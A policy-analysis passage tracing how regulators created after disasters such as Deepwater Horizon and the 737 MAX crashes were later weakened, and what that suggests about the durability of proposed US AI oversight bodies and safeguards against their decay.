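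The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents on about $14 million a year, requested $0 in its *Budget Request FY 2027*. The request was Trump's sixth attempt since 2017 to close the board. The White House said the board is unconstitutional and duplicates the work of the environmental and workplace-safety regulators (Sherwood, 2026, *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*). Those regulators' powers do overlap with the board's, but without the board they would have to investigate accidents that their own inspectors might have prevented.

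Congress has refused every time, and in January 2026 it funded the Chemical Safety Board by votes of 82 to 15 and 397 to 28, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. But for 2027, House appropriators proposed only $8 million. On May 26, a chemical tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. Eight days later the House Appropriations Committee restored the full $14 million, according to the Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026). The money was still not secure by August, when the two chambers had passed rival stopgap bills that would expire on December 4 and December 11, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies*.

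Trump has also left three of the board's five seats empty. A president who cannot persuade Congress to abolish a board can still shrink it by not replacing members when their terms end. Vacancies had already reduced the board to a single member in 2020.

### Offshore leasing and safety rejoined

On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the offshore leasing and safety bureaus that his department had separated after Deepwater Horizon. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* says the two bureaus had duplicate executives, computer systems and support staff, which is a reasonable point because they already shared several offices. The order also attributes the disaster mainly to failures by companies rather than to the old agency's structure, but it leaves out the national commission's finding that the pursuit of revenue had long outweighed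 safety at that agency.

The Interior Department's plan to recombine its offshore leasing and safety bureaus only partly reverses the 2011 reform that split them, though NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* calls it a reversal. Revenue collection remains separate, and the two bureaus had always reported to the same assistant secretary. They will now share a boss one level lower.

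The merger attracted little attention in Congress. Some lawmakers seemed unfamiliar with the plan in April, according to *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Huffman's office. Such low interest sixteen years after the spill is close to what Downs would have predicted.

An earlier change drew even less notice. In 2019 the safety bureau loosened the well-control rule it had written three years before. Companies still had to have outsiders check their blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a runaway well, but those outsiders no longer needed the bureau's approval. A later administration tightened parts of the rule again in 2023.

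The department carried out about 12,000 offshore inspections in 2025, before the merger, so that figure cannot show whether the merged bureau will be as strict. The bureau's director must report on the safety program within a year, but only to the Interior Secretary.

### Boeing gets its certificates back

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two of the aircraft crashed, and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to fly. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) found that production quality over eight months was comparable whether it or Boeing issued the certificates, and on July 20, 2026, it let Boeing issue all of them again. It says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production.

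This change has the best support, because the FAA compared the two arrangements before choosing one. The test was limited, since Boeing knew the FAA was watching and the results concern manufacturing, whereas the MAX crashed because of its design. The tighter control over design seems to have lasted. When it approved the 737 MAX 7 in August, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerts.

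### The audit overseer's new masters

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) funds itself through a compulsory fee, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its budget and appoints its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could dismiss those members at will. In 2025 the House voted to fold the PCAOB into the SEC, but the plan failed in the Senate.

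In July 2025 the chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), Erica Williams, resigned at the request of SEC chairman Paul Atkins, according to Parker Poe (2026). The SEC then installed a new board and cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million. It also cut the accounting support fee that funds the PCAOB by 18.4% and the chair's pay by 52%, CFO Dive reported. The pay cut is easy to defend, since the chair had been earning $672,676, far more than most senior officials.

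In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, Atkins (2026) described the smaller budget as a first step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission. A board member argued in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* that falling rates of deficient audits should justify a smaller budget if rising rates had justified a larger one. The rates did fall in 2024 and 2025, but the budget was growing at the time and may have helped bring them down.

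### How long the reforms lasted

In the table, a major weakening is a change that has taken effect and either reduced a body's money, staff, powers or independence, or loosened its main safeguard.

| Body | Disaster | First major weakening | Full years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Three Mile Island, 1979 | White House review of its rules, 2025 | 45 |
| Chemical Safety Board | Phillips explosion in Texas, 1989 | Vacancies left one member, 2020 | 30 |
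| Offshore regulators | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Looser well-control rule, 2019 | 9 |
| FAA control of Boeing's certificates | First 737 MAX crash, 2018 | Partial return to Boeing, 2025 | 6 |
| PCAOB | Enron, 2001 | Members lost protection from dismissal, 2010 | 8 |

Three of the five regulators weakened within ten years, though the dates are debatable. Someone who thinks the 2010 ruling made little practical difference might date the PCAOB's weakening to its upheaval in 2025, 23 years after it was created. The FAA would say it has relaxed a temporary restriction without weakening anything.

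Bernstein's theory does not fit the timing well. Four of the five dates fall within Trump's two terms, when the NRC was 50 years old and Congress's 2020 reform of aircraft certification was not yet five. If age were the main cause, these bodies should have weakened at similar ages. In these cases, a change of president mattered more than a slow drift toward industry, though five cases cannot settle the question.

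### What would weaken first in an AI regulator

Access that depends on a company's consent would probably be lost first, because ending it doesn't require repealing a law or cutting a budget. A developer can shorten the testing period or narrow an outside evaluator's scope, and the public may never hear of it. The pause in CAISI's public reports in June 2026 showed that a testing body can weaken without any change in the law.

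If oversight under the FRONTIER Act weakened, it would probably be through the loss of the experts who oversee the private auditors. The July text provides no money for the office that would license those auditors. If that office shrank, developers would still hire auditors and publish reports, but fewer officials would be able to judge the quality of the audits. Offshore regulation changed in a similar way in 2019, when outside checks continued without government approval of those who did them.

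SAFE AI's evaluators would be public employees, so they would depend more on annual budgets. Like the other two main bills, SAFE AI puts its regulator in the Commerce Department. The department also handles weather satellites, export promotion and the 2030 census, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. An AI office would compete with these for money every year. Because all three schemes would be in the same department, a single Secretary could weaken any of them by leaving posts empty.

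How easily people would notice the regulator weakening depends on what happens when it doesn't act. Under the MONITOR Act, which requires approval before release, a short-staffed regulator would delay new models and companies would complain. Congress might respond by adding staff, as it did for drug reviews in 1992, or by setting deadlines, as Trump did for the NRC. Under FRONTIER's emergency power, a short-staffed office would miss dangers, and no company would have a reason to object.

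Fast technical change could weaken a regulator further even if its budget isn't cut. The House Science Committee's bill would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI through 2032. If the testing workload doubled every year and that money kept buying the same amount of testing, a center that could do all the work in the first year could do only an eighth of it in the fourth. Better testing tools would slow the decline, but CAISI would also have to learn how to test for new dangers.

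Complexity can also make even honest regulators depend on companies. Moss and Carpenter cite work by Nolan McCarty showing that officials in a complex field may favor industry because only industry has the information they need. Another contributor, Luigi Zingales, warns that an industry can influence the outside experts on whom a regulator relies. Both problems are likely in AI, where evaluators need developers' cooperation to study unreleased models.

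Rapid progress in AI adds to the danger that a regulator will weaken, but it may also produce new incidents that revive public attention, as the Longview disaster did for the Chemical Safety Board. Slower progress would not remove the danger, since the regulators of offshore drilling and nuclear power weakened even though those industries changed far more slowly than AI.

### Protections against decay

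| Protection | AI texts that include some version of it |
|---|---|
| Dedicated funding | Great American AI Act draft: fees on developers and auditors |
| Fixed terms for leaders | None in the July FRONTIER text |
| Deadlines a court might enforce | FRONTIER: 180 days for the main rules |
| Public reporting | FRONTIER: redacted audit reports; OpenAI's blueprint: CAISI's findings |
| Scheduled expiry or review | Great American AI Act draft: audits end after three years; Hawley-Blumenthal bill: program ends after seven |
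| Overlapping state authority | SAFE AI, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER leave stronger state laws in place |

**Funding.** Fees protect an agency's budget only if the agency can spend them without outside approval. The SEC cut the PCAOB's budget even though a compulsory fee funds it. The NRC also relied mostly on fees in 1998, when Senator Pete Domenici, who led the subcommittee responsible for its budget, threatened to cut that budget by about a third. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote, but in 2025 Congress nearly halved the maximum it could take. Annual votes on funding, however, have so far saved the Chemical Safety Board, because its supporters in Congress could overrule the president.

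Fixed terms have lost most of their value since *Trump v. Slaughter* let presidents dismiss the leaders of most independent agencies at will. They can also weaken an agency, because a president can let members' terms expire and leave the seats empty. A law could reduce that risk by letting members stay until the Senate confirms their successors.

Courts can force a neglectful agency to act if the law sets a clear duty and somebody has the right to sue. Such a lawsuit led the Chemical Safety Board to write its accident-reporting rule. FRONTIER's 180-day deadline is clear, but members of the public might struggle to show that missing it had injured them, while a developer facing suspension could easily show injury. An AI law could give state attorneys general an explicit right to sue over missed deadlines.

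Publication makes it easier to notice when a regulator is weakening, especially if the regulator cannot stop publishing. A legal duty to publish would have made the June pause at CAISI harder to order. FRONTIER's yearly report on the auditors' independence would address weakening more directly if it also covered the regulator's own staffing, vacancies and unfinished reviews.

The scheduled reviews in the AI texts have a serious flaw. The audit requirement in the Great American AI Act draft expires after three years unless Congress renews it, so it would disappear if Congress had lost interest by then. Aviation offers a better model. In May 2025 the FAA gave Boeing another three years of authority to certify on the agency's behalf, and that authority will end unless the FAA renews it again. An AI law could likewise make each auditor's license expire unless renewed, while keeping the audit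 requirement in place.

State authority may be the best of these protections, because a president cannot dismiss a state's regulators or cut their budgets. Moss and Carpenter cite research suggesting that state and local officials can offset business influence when they comment on federal rules. McCarty's work suggests, however, that dividing oversight among several agencies could leave each with too little expertise. Nuclear power has no state backup. Federal law bars states from regulating reactors' radiation safety, so no state could take over when the White House tightened its control of the NRC. In contrast, Illinois's compulsory AI audits, due to begin in 2028, could continue even if a federal AI office stopped reading its own audits.
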